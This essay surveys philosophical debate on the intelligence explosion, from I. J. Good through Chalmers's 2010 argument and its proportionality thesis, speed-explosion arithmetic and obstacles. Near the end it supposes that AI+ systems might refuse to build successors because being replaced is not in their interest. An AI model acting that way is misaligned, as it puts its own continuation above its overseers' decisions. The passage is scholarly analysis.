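# Academic philosophy and the singularity since 2010

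## The singularity idea before philosophers took it up

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, as each generation of intelligent systems designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965. Many people now call it "the singularity", a word that also has other meanings. For more than four decades, most discussion of the idea took place outside universities, among science fiction writers, futurists and programmers. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's reasoning as an argument with explicit premises, in a long paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In 2012 the journal printed 26 commentaries on the paper, followed by his reply.

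### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, and by the mid-1960s he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper's fifty-odd pages deal with meaning, recall and a theory of how groups of neurons work together, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry. The explosion takes up one paragraph:

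1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was obedient enough to explain how they could control it. People who quote the passage often leave out this condition.

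The move from step 3 to step 4 leaves out some reasoning, since step 3 compares the machine only with humans. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing reasoning. The first machine, M1, is more intelligent than any human, so it is better than any human at designing machines. It can therefore design something more intelligent than the best machine humans could design. Humans designed M1, so M1 can design a machine more intelligent than itself, M2. The same reasoning applies to M2 and its successors, and if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

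Good's reasoning shows that each machine improves on the last, but not by how much. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement, however many generations there are. An explosion requires the improvements to keep up their size, and Good's paragraph contains no argument that they will. Much of the later philosophical dispute is about this gap.

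Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had described the idea with more practical detail and more doubts. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more in cost would reach "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point he expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He also thought the plan might fail because a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. There might also be a ceiling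 on machine intelligence, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

By 1965 Good was also answering people who saw no point in building a machine with ordinary human abilities when ordinary humans were already available. He agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. To suggest what that machine would be worth, he cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and noted that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more. His predictions of when it would arrive were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he judged it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

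### One word, several meanings

Good did not use the word "singularity", which came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he put the idea into a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which is quoted in the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will have reached a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was worried partly as a novelist, because he thought nobody could realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future any more. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

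Vinge (1993) gave a longer statement of the idea ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways it might come about: artificial intelligence, large computer networks that "wake up", interfaces between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

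Vinge quoted Good's paper, and his own account includes the same feedback, in which more intelligent beings create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales. He thought Good had caught the essence of the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which is that the resulting machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also distinguished a faster mind from a better one, suggesting that a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight. That distinction matters for the related idea of a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones, because greater speed alone may not mean greater intelligence.

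The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which had a different emphasis, on trends. Computing power, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans have all improved at a roughly exponential rate. Kurzweil extends these trends to predict human-level AI by 2030 and, according to an entry on the web forum LessWrong, the singularity itself in 2045.

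By 2007 people were conflating these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist without a university post, tried to separate them in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), then called the Singularity Institute. He identified three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
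| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
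| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it hits physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending the historical trend in computing power to 2099, past the first machine smarter than any human, contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, which expects progress to speed up once the researchers are machines running much faster than neurons.

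Yudkowsky belonged to one of the three schools, so he was not neutral, but his division is useful and Chalmers cites it. It also shows why the choice of meaning matters for philosophy. If the strong event horizon claim were true, there would be little point in asking which values to give a superintelligent machine or what would become of us afterwards. But the claim looks too strong. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. Yet you can be quite sure that Deep Blue will beat an amateur even if you can't predict any of its moves.

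Chalmers defined the term a little differently, distinguishing three senses. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, the only one for which he used the word, is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity. He seems to have given up the strict sense with some regret. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to his commentators, he recalled his fascination with the idea that all of human history might converge to a single point, and admitted some disappointment that the idea had receded.

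### Who discussed it before 2010

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the singularity had not greatly interested academic philosophers, cognitive scientists or AI researchers, though one might expect it to. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his article at the time. Later discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and media, and Singularity Institute workshops.

Some of the discussion on online forums was serious. In September 1998 members of the Extropians email list, which drew enthusiasts of radical technological change, spent two weeks arguing over Vinge's idea, with Vinge taking part. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, collects fifteen of the messages, beginning with the question of whether humans could understand posthumans at all. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky both contributed. Ten years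 later they argued at length on a blog over how sudden an intelligence explosion would be, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. According to Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

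Chalmers listed exceptions to the academic neglect in a footnote. He named work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998, 2003), Hanson (2008), the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988, 1998) and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2005). He cited Hofstadter's paper for its scepticism about forecasts measured in decades. Hofstadter had organised symposia on the prospect of superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. The footnote also mentions activities at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford.

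Bostrom's 2003 paper in the journal *Futures* gives an idea of what academic discussion looked like when it did happen. He argued that machines had a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within 50 years and that the prospect deserved serious attention. Five commentators responded, and Bostrom replied to each in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. One doubted that AI research was heading towards such machines. Another held that history is shaped by knowledge spread among many reasonably well-off people, so a few superhuman computers in elite hands would matter less than Bostrom supposed. A third thought the development undesirable. Only Jerry Ravetz came near Good's feedback loop. He objected that software gets more bug-ridden as it gets more complex, and that anyone who knows how IT systems malfunction will stop fantasising about machines "just getting smarter and smarter".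 Bostrom answered that this counted at most against hand-written programs, since a machine modelled on the brain would tolerate errors as brains do. Nobody in the exchange, as Bostrom reports it, asked whether a smarter designer must produce a still smarter one.

The academics were also less separate from the others than the footnote suggests. Hanson posted on the Extropians list, and Bostrom says in the same reply that he took part in the transhumanist movement, which hopes to use technology to improve on the human condition.

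Chalmers suggested that other academics had perhaps stayed away because of the idea's highly speculative flavour, and he called their resistance a shame. His guess is plausible, though he had no survey to support it, and there are other possible reasons. Good's predicted date of 1978 had passed, and Vinge himself mentioned the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. Reputation may also have played a part. In 2007 Yudkowsky complained of a popular fourth meaning of "singularity", in which a bunch of crazy nerds expects some unspecified huge thing to happen, and he summed up the attitude as "geek religion".

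### Chalmers and the journal

Chalmers's reputation made him an unlikely person to take up the singularity, although his biography made it rather likely. Philosophers knew him for his work on consciousness, especially the "hard problem" of why physical processing in a brain comes with any experience. He had raised the problem in the mid-1990s, and it made him one of the best-known philosophers of mind of his generation. In 2010 he worked at the Australian National University.

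David Chalmers first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana. He later wrote that it felt like his own idea, though he suspected that others had influenced him. He had certainly come across Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which discusses it. In 1996 he argued for the possibility on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, against a background of AI researchers that included Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. He met the word "singularity" a year later, on Yudkowsky's website.

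Chalmers's paper began with an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, a public conference held by the Singularity Institute. He then took the material to more academic audiences, including at New York University, Delhi, West Point and Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics hosted him in May 2010. He acknowledged that others had discussed his main themes many times. He wanted to discuss them more rigorously than earlier published work had, and to bring them to philosophers and scientists who might contribute.

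Chalmers also gave the talk as a plenary lecture at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, which led to the symposium. In *Introduction*, Uziel Awret (2012) says that he and Chalmers discussed the lecture at one of the conference's closing parties and agreed that it would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, with Awret as guest editor. The journal, published by Imprint Academic, covers consciousness across philosophy, the sciences and the humanities, and Awret describes its credo as exploring controversies. It therefore had room for a subject that might not have fitted a narrower philosophy journal.

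Chalmers's paper appeared as a target article, a format in which a journal publishes one substantial paper, invites people from several fields to comment on it, prints their comments together, and gives the author the last word. His 1995 paper on the hard problem had appeared in the same format in the same journal. Because the critics all respond to one text, a reader can see which premise each of them rejects, or that a critic rejects none in particular. But the commentators are not a random sample of expert opinion, since an editor invites many of them and the rest volunteer, and nobody replies to the author's answers.

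Awret received enough commentaries to fill two issues. The commentators included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist, a psychiatrist and two writers. Among them, Bostrom, Hanson, Kurzweil, and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute had kept the subject under discussion before 2010.

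## Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion

Chalmers wanted to set out Good's reasoning so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He did not claim to have knockdown arguments for the premises. Chalmers began by defining three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

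1. Before long, absent defeaters, we will have AI.
2. Soon after AI arrives, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow.
3. Soon after AI+ arrives, absent defeaters, AI++ will follow.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

He called premise 1 the equivalence premise, premise 2 the extension premise and premise 3 the amplification premise.

The time limits in Chalmers's argument are generous. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", so it also means roughly within centuries. Singularity advocates usually talked about decades, and Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021. A critic who thinks that human-level AI is 150 years away can still accept Chalmers's argument.

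Chalmers concluded that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war is a defeater, and so is a decision to ban the research. A broader definition, covering anything that prevents a singularity, would make the conclusion close to trivial. Under Chalmers's definition, the conclusion can be false. If designing smarter machines gets harder and harder until no machine can manage it, the capacity itself is missing and there is no defeater. But in a footnote, Chalmers allowed that one might class a shortage of resources either as a defeater or as a lack of capacity. This seems an important concession, because running out of energy or money is one of the more likely ways for the process to stall, and whether that would refute the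 argument depends on how one classes it.

### Reaching human level

Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. One appeals to whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argued that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we do, there will be AI. He supported the claim that the brain is a machine by pointing out that every organ appears to be a system of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways. To show that we could emulate it, he argued that a simulation can copy microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that copying those is enough to emulate any machine. This shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. To support the claim that we could do it within centuries, Chalmers relied on a looser observation, that our understanding of biological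 machines and our ability to simulate them keep improving with no limit in sight.

Several well-known objections to AI challenge this argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued, partly from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems, that human thought exceeds what any computer could do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replied that his argument does not require an AI to be a conventional computer, or a computer at all. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures but is still a mechanical system. If he is right, engineers could try to build artificial systems that use the same processes.

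The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected instead that a system could behave just as we do and still lack a mind. Searle's best-known example is a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Block imagined a machine that simply looks up a sensible reply to anything anyone might say to it. Chalmers disagreed with them, but he did not want the intelligence explosion to depend on that dispute. He stipulated that, for this argument, intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. If machines produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they understand anything.

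Chalmers's stipulation that intelligence depends only on a system's outputs seems fair, and it fits Good's reasoning well, because each machine only has to produce a design for the next one, and a design is an output. But the argument then leaves open whether superintelligent machines would be conscious, or whether their existence would be good for anyone. The stipulation also doesn't address the objections of Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus, who doubt that a computer could match human outputs.

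Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that the brain is not mechanical. On this view, nonphysical processes affect what the brain does, and we may be unable to emulate or create them. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but this objection requires a strong form, for which he saw little evidence. He also thought that even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, we could probably emulate its role. He did not regard the matter as entirely settled.

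His other argument for premise 1 appeals to evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so we should be able to produce it too, and much faster, because we can use our intelligence. A critic might answer that evolution needed supernatural help, an enormously complicated history that we could never copy, or an extraordinary amount of luck. Chalmers suggested rewording the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it. The objection about luck proved the hardest to answer. After Shulman and Bostrom developed it in their commentary, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support premise 1.

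### Getting past human level

Chalmers began his case for premise 2 by observing that every computer product is soon obsolete, so the first human-level AI should be too. More exactly, he argued that people will make AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Once they have such a method, they will be able to extend it, and extending it will yield AI+.

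Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not an extendible method because, as Chalmers remarked, better sex would not make our babies geniuses. He thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because one can improve a program, a learning algorithm or an evolutionary algorithm and then run it for longer, but that brain emulation probably is not, because a more accurate emulation of an average brain is still an average brain.

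Emulation, the method that best supports premise 1, gives premise 2 very little support. Chalmers recognized this but argued that emulation would still help, because emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, we could modify them, and studying them would teach us a great deal about cognition. He therefore needed only the weaker claim that we will make AI either by an extendible method or by one that soon leads to an extendible method. That is plausible, though it makes premise 2 partly a prediction about how research will go.

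The argument also has a smaller gap. Chalmers said that the rest of it follows from the definition of an extendible method, but an AI need only match an average human, while an AI+ must beat the most intelligent one. An improvement that lifts a machine from average to slightly above average doesn't produce an AI+, so the method has to extend far enough to cover the range from the average human to the most intelligent. That range may be small compared with what is possible, in which case a few improvements would cover it. Chalmers seems to have thought so, writing in 2012 that "small finite extendibility is enough". Recent opinion tends to agree that the crossing would be quick. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses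 in 90% of fields.

An opponent could also hold that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, that we are on a local peak with no easy path to anything higher, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. Chalmers found these ideas possible but not very plausible. He added that methods such as drugs, genetic changes or brain implants might lead to greater intelligence without human-level AI. He expected such enhancement to be at best the first stage of an explosion, since biological tissue limits a brain's speed and the brain's architecture may limit what it can think.

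### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 is Good's loop, and here Chalmers turned it into a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and let AI₀ be its creator. Let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them, and say that one system is *significantly* more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Then:

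- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

By definition, an AI₁ exists if any AI+ does. On any sensible measure of intelligence, it is hard to deny that endless steps of size δ or more eventually reach superintelligence. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that each system will produce a significantly better one. Chalmers traced this claim to one substantive assumption, that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create. The general idea, which he called a proportionality thesis, is that whenever intelligence rises, or at least rises in a certain way, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion.

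The thesis closes the gap in Good's reasoning, but only because Chalmers assumes that every step is at least δ, so the steps cannot dwindle. That assumption makes a large difference. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting value, which passes 100 when n = 49. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting value.

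| Generations | Gain of 10% every time | Gain that halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.214 |

In the halving case, intelligence never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level, however long the process runs. There is no explosion, even though every machine is smarter than its maker, as Good said.

Gains can also shrink with each generation without intelligence ever reaching a ceiling. If the first generation gains 10%, and each later generation gains 10% divided by its number (5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence eventually exceeds any given level, but a hundredfold rise takes about 60 billion billion generations. A critic of premise 3 therefore doesn't need to find an upper limit on intelligence, because slowly shrinking returns are enough to rule out "soon after".

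Chalmers needed proportionality to hold only for some class of systems in which each member can produce a better one, and only for enough steps, say 100, to reach superintelligence. He also pointed out that the recursion could start below human level, with a much less intelligent program that could repeatedly improve itself by significant amounts, although he was not sure that any such programs exist.

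Another complication is that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. Suppose that successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. If we replace each score x with 2 − 1/x, the same machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2, so the explosion disappears. Chalmers knew that rescaling could break the argument, and he answered that we should consider only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. That is reasonable, but our intuitions come from comparing humans with one another and with animals, and it isn't clear that they determine a scale for machines far beyond us.

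In his 2012 reply, Chalmers repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers can teach other teachers, so a superteacher could teach even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Almost nobody expects one. Chalmers suggested that we may be unable to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, partly because pupils' brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so whatever makes Good's version plausible has to be some fact about designing machines.

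### The speed explosion

The induction does not imply that the steps would be quick. If each generation took two years of work at human speed, 49 generations would take 98 years, longer than "within decades" suggests. Chalmers therefore added that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than brains.

This brings in the speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are human-level AIs running on the latest chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so they fit two years of work into one calendar year. After that a doubling takes six months, then three, and so on. The total time is

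2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If S is the total in years, the terms after the first add up to S/2, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. After ten doublings, the machines run about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they run about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain.

Yudkowsky gave this version in 1996, and Chalmers quoted it, but he credited the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reasoned a little differently. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that the rate of progress is proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once machines can do computer science, money buys researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more researchers. He wrote c for the size of the community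 (with c = 1 for the human one), R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and A for a constant that matches the four-year halving, and derived

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the c² term, c goes to infinity in a finite time for any positive R. With R = 1, meaning enough spending to match the whole human community in a year at the starting price, this takes between four and five years. At a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years. Solomonoff's explosion involves growth in numbers as much as in speed, and Chalmers noted in a footnote that it could be called a "population explosion". Solomonoff did not think c would actually become infinite. He said that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he expected a growth factor of at least 100 instead.

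Hanson (1996) objected to Yudkowsky's version almost at once in a message to the Extropians list, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He wrote that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. Yudkowsky (1998) largely agreed in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, describing the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback and saying that endless doubling at a fixed rate "is not justified".

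Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but thought it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits. A limit on speed would barely matter to the argument. Suppose that each generation is both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that speed stops rising after ten doublings. Each later generation then takes about 17 hours, and the 39 generations still needed for a hundredfold rise in intelligence take four weeks. The assumption that every generation takes two subjective years, which Hanson questioned, matters much more. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory to make the chip. Any step that runs at ordinary speed sets a minimum length for a generation, so the series no longer adds up to four years.

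### The argument without intelligence

The argument so far assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between any two systems. Many people deny this. Some think there are many mental abilities, none of which deserves to be called intelligence. Others think the abilities that go together in humans need not go together in machines. Chalmers responded by restating the argument in terms of two specific capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings an equal or greater increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is a capacity we care about that rises with G. If we can make systems with more G than we have, then absent defeaters, G will explode, and so will H.

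For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability. It is plausible that we can write programs that program better than we do, that those programs could write better ones in turn, and that reasoning ability would rise along the way.

The formal version requires a few definitions. A parameter is a function that gives each cognitive system a positive number, and it measures a capacity if it ranks systems in the order of that capacity. Then:

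- **G′(x)** is the highest value of G that system x has the capacity to give to something it creates.
- **G strictly tracks H** if, whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). If a has twice as much G as b, it has at least twice as much H.
- **G loosely tracks H** if, for every level y, there is some level x such that every system with G above x has H above y.
- **G is self-amplifying** relative to us if G′(us) > G(us), and G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from us, meaning every system in a chain of creation that starts with us and in which G always rises.

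Suppose we score 100 on G and the best system we can create, AI₁, scores 110. AI₁ has 1.1 times as much G as we have, so by strict tracking G′(AI₁) is at least 1.1 times G′(us), or 1.1 × 110 = 121. AI₁ can therefore create a system that scores at least 121, which can create one that scores at least 133.1, and so on. In general, if δ is now the ratio between the scores of AI₁ and its creator, each system can create another with at least δ times its own G. G therefore rises past any level, and since G loosely tracks H, H does too.

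The proof fails in the halving example because G does not strictly track G′. AI₁ scores 110 but can only create a system that scores 115.5, so the ratio G′(AI₁)/G′(us) is 115.5/110, or 1.05, which is less than 1.1. The proportionality thesis is now part of the definition of self-amplification.

Loose tracking is a much weaker condition. In Chalmers's illustration, a hundredfold rise in H might need a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows 10% a generation, that takes 73 generations instead of 49. But if H starts at 1 and rises by one point for every tenfold rise in G, then G still loosely tracks H, and a hundredfold rise in H takes almost 2,400 generations. The formal argument's conclusion has no time limit, so this case counts as an explosion of H even though it might take a very long time.

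Chalmers thought this version showed how much depends on correlations. People care about a singularity because they care about the capacity to do science, make weapons, take over the world or be happy. Few of these capacities are self-amplifying, and the others will explode only if they are connected to something that is. He offered a weaker requirement, that G track the capacity to *create* systems with H rather than H itself. For example, there is little reason to expect a brilliant designer to be happy, but it might well be good at designing happy systems, though it might not want to.

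The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York in 2009, thought it was empty. He complained that Chalmers had not defined AI, AI+ or AI++, that he had given no positive reasons for his premises, and that "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to "X is true unless something proves it isn't". He was particularly scathing about G, saying that when people asked what intelligence meant, Chalmers fell back on an unspecified quantity and connected it to an unspecified set of capacities by an unspecified mathematical function.

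The published paper answers most of this. It defines the three levels, argues for each premise, and restricts defeaters in the way described above. The two tracking relations now specify precisely what the function connecting G and H must be like. The paper leaves G unspecified on purpose because G is a variable. The theorem applies to anything that satisfies the definition, just as a theorem about prime numbers need not mention any particular prime.

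The argument matters only if something satisfies the definition of G, and Chalmers does not show that anything does. He gave programming ability as a candidate, but offered little support beyond saying that it was "not unreasonable" to think it qualifies. The scale problem also returns. To measure a capacity, a parameter only has to put systems in the right order, but strict tracking compares ratios. Suppose a series of machines scores 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and each machine, wherever it lies on the scale, can build one that halves the remaining distance to 2. Rescored as 1/(2 − x), the machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and satisfy strict tracking perfectly. So a process that stalls on one scale can be self-amplifying on another. Chalmers mentioned in brackets that one might also require degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity in some formal or intuitive sense. That requirement should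 not be optional. Anyone who wants to use the argument has to name a particular G, say what it means to have 10% more of it, and give evidence that systems with 10% more can build systems with 10% more. Pigliucci was right that this hard part had not been done, although he was wrong that the idea is too vague to assess.

### Obstacles

Chalmers listed three kinds of obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Structural obstacles would prevent a capacity from amplifying itself, correlation obstacles would prevent its growth from producing growth in other capacities, and manifestation obstacles would prevent systems from using the capacities they have.

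A structural obstacle is anything that leaves us without a relevant self-amplifying capacity. One possible obstacle is that we are near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers thought this unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the limit so recently. Another is that higher levels exist but we are not clever enough to begin the process of reaching them. He answered that his arguments for premises 1 and 2 already give some reason to think we can begin it. A third is that gradual improvement might get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse. He replied that a mind might improve in an enormous number of directions, and that a designer, unlike evolution, can see a promising region some way off and leap to it.

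Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replied that a 10% increase in intelligence-related abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, making the next increase significantly greater than 10%. His evidence was that small differences between human designers lead to large differences in what they design. For example, he thought Turing was not so different from an average person, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

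The Turing comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show much about proportionality. Turing's computer was far less intelligent than Turing, so the comparison shows how much better one designer's products are than another's but doesn't show whether those products could outdo their designer. It also covers only the human level, and returns that were very steep there but flattened out soon above it would fit the same evidence. Attempts to test the thesis came later, mostly after 2013. As a fallback, Chalmers argued that a modest rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

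A correlation obstacle arises if G explodes but the abilities we care about do not increase with it. Machines might become excellent programmers but remain poor at solving social problems, waging war or making peace. Chalmers considered the extent of such correlations an open question, but he suspected there would be enough of them to make any explosion interesting. One reason was that a system's design ability should correlate better with its capacity to build systems that have some other ability than with that ability itself.

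Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters in Chalmers's argument. Some are situational, such as a world war, a nanotechnology accident, or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers admitted that most feedback loops in nature die out when resources run out, but thought that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+. Other defeaters are motivational. People may not want to create AI+, or governments may forbid it. The consensus among cadets and staff he spoke to at the West Point military academy was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. AI+ systems might also refuse to build their successors, either because we designed them to refuse or because they conclude that being replaced is not in their interest. Good had raised the same worry in 1962. A believer in the singularity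 could reply that it takes only one AI+ that badly wants to create a better one. Chalmers thought this might be right if that system came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to stop it.

Chalmers thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious, and motivational ones the most likely. His argument sets these obstacles aside from the start, so someone could accept every premise and still think that superintelligence will probably never exist. In 2012 he shifted his emphasis, writing that the success of his arguments, and the prospects for a full-blown singularity, "may turn largely" on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on these questions.

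### Chalmers's forecast

Chalmers argued that the singularity deserves to be taken very seriously, but his own forecast was cautious. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put his credence in its arrival before 2100 at over one half. He distrusted forecasts that extend hardware trends, because he thought that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also distrusted forecasts based on brain emulation, because he had the impression that most neuroscientists found them too optimistic. AI researchers had a long history of announcing promising methods and then being disappointed. Many of their predictions had not been obviously unreasonable at the time, so he thought their failure should make us revise our expectations significantly.

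Forecasts have become much shorter since then. CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), reported that the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. Even ten years falls within the period in which Chalmers would have been surprised to see a machine of ordinary human intelligence.

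## The 2012 replies on whether an intelligence explosion will happen

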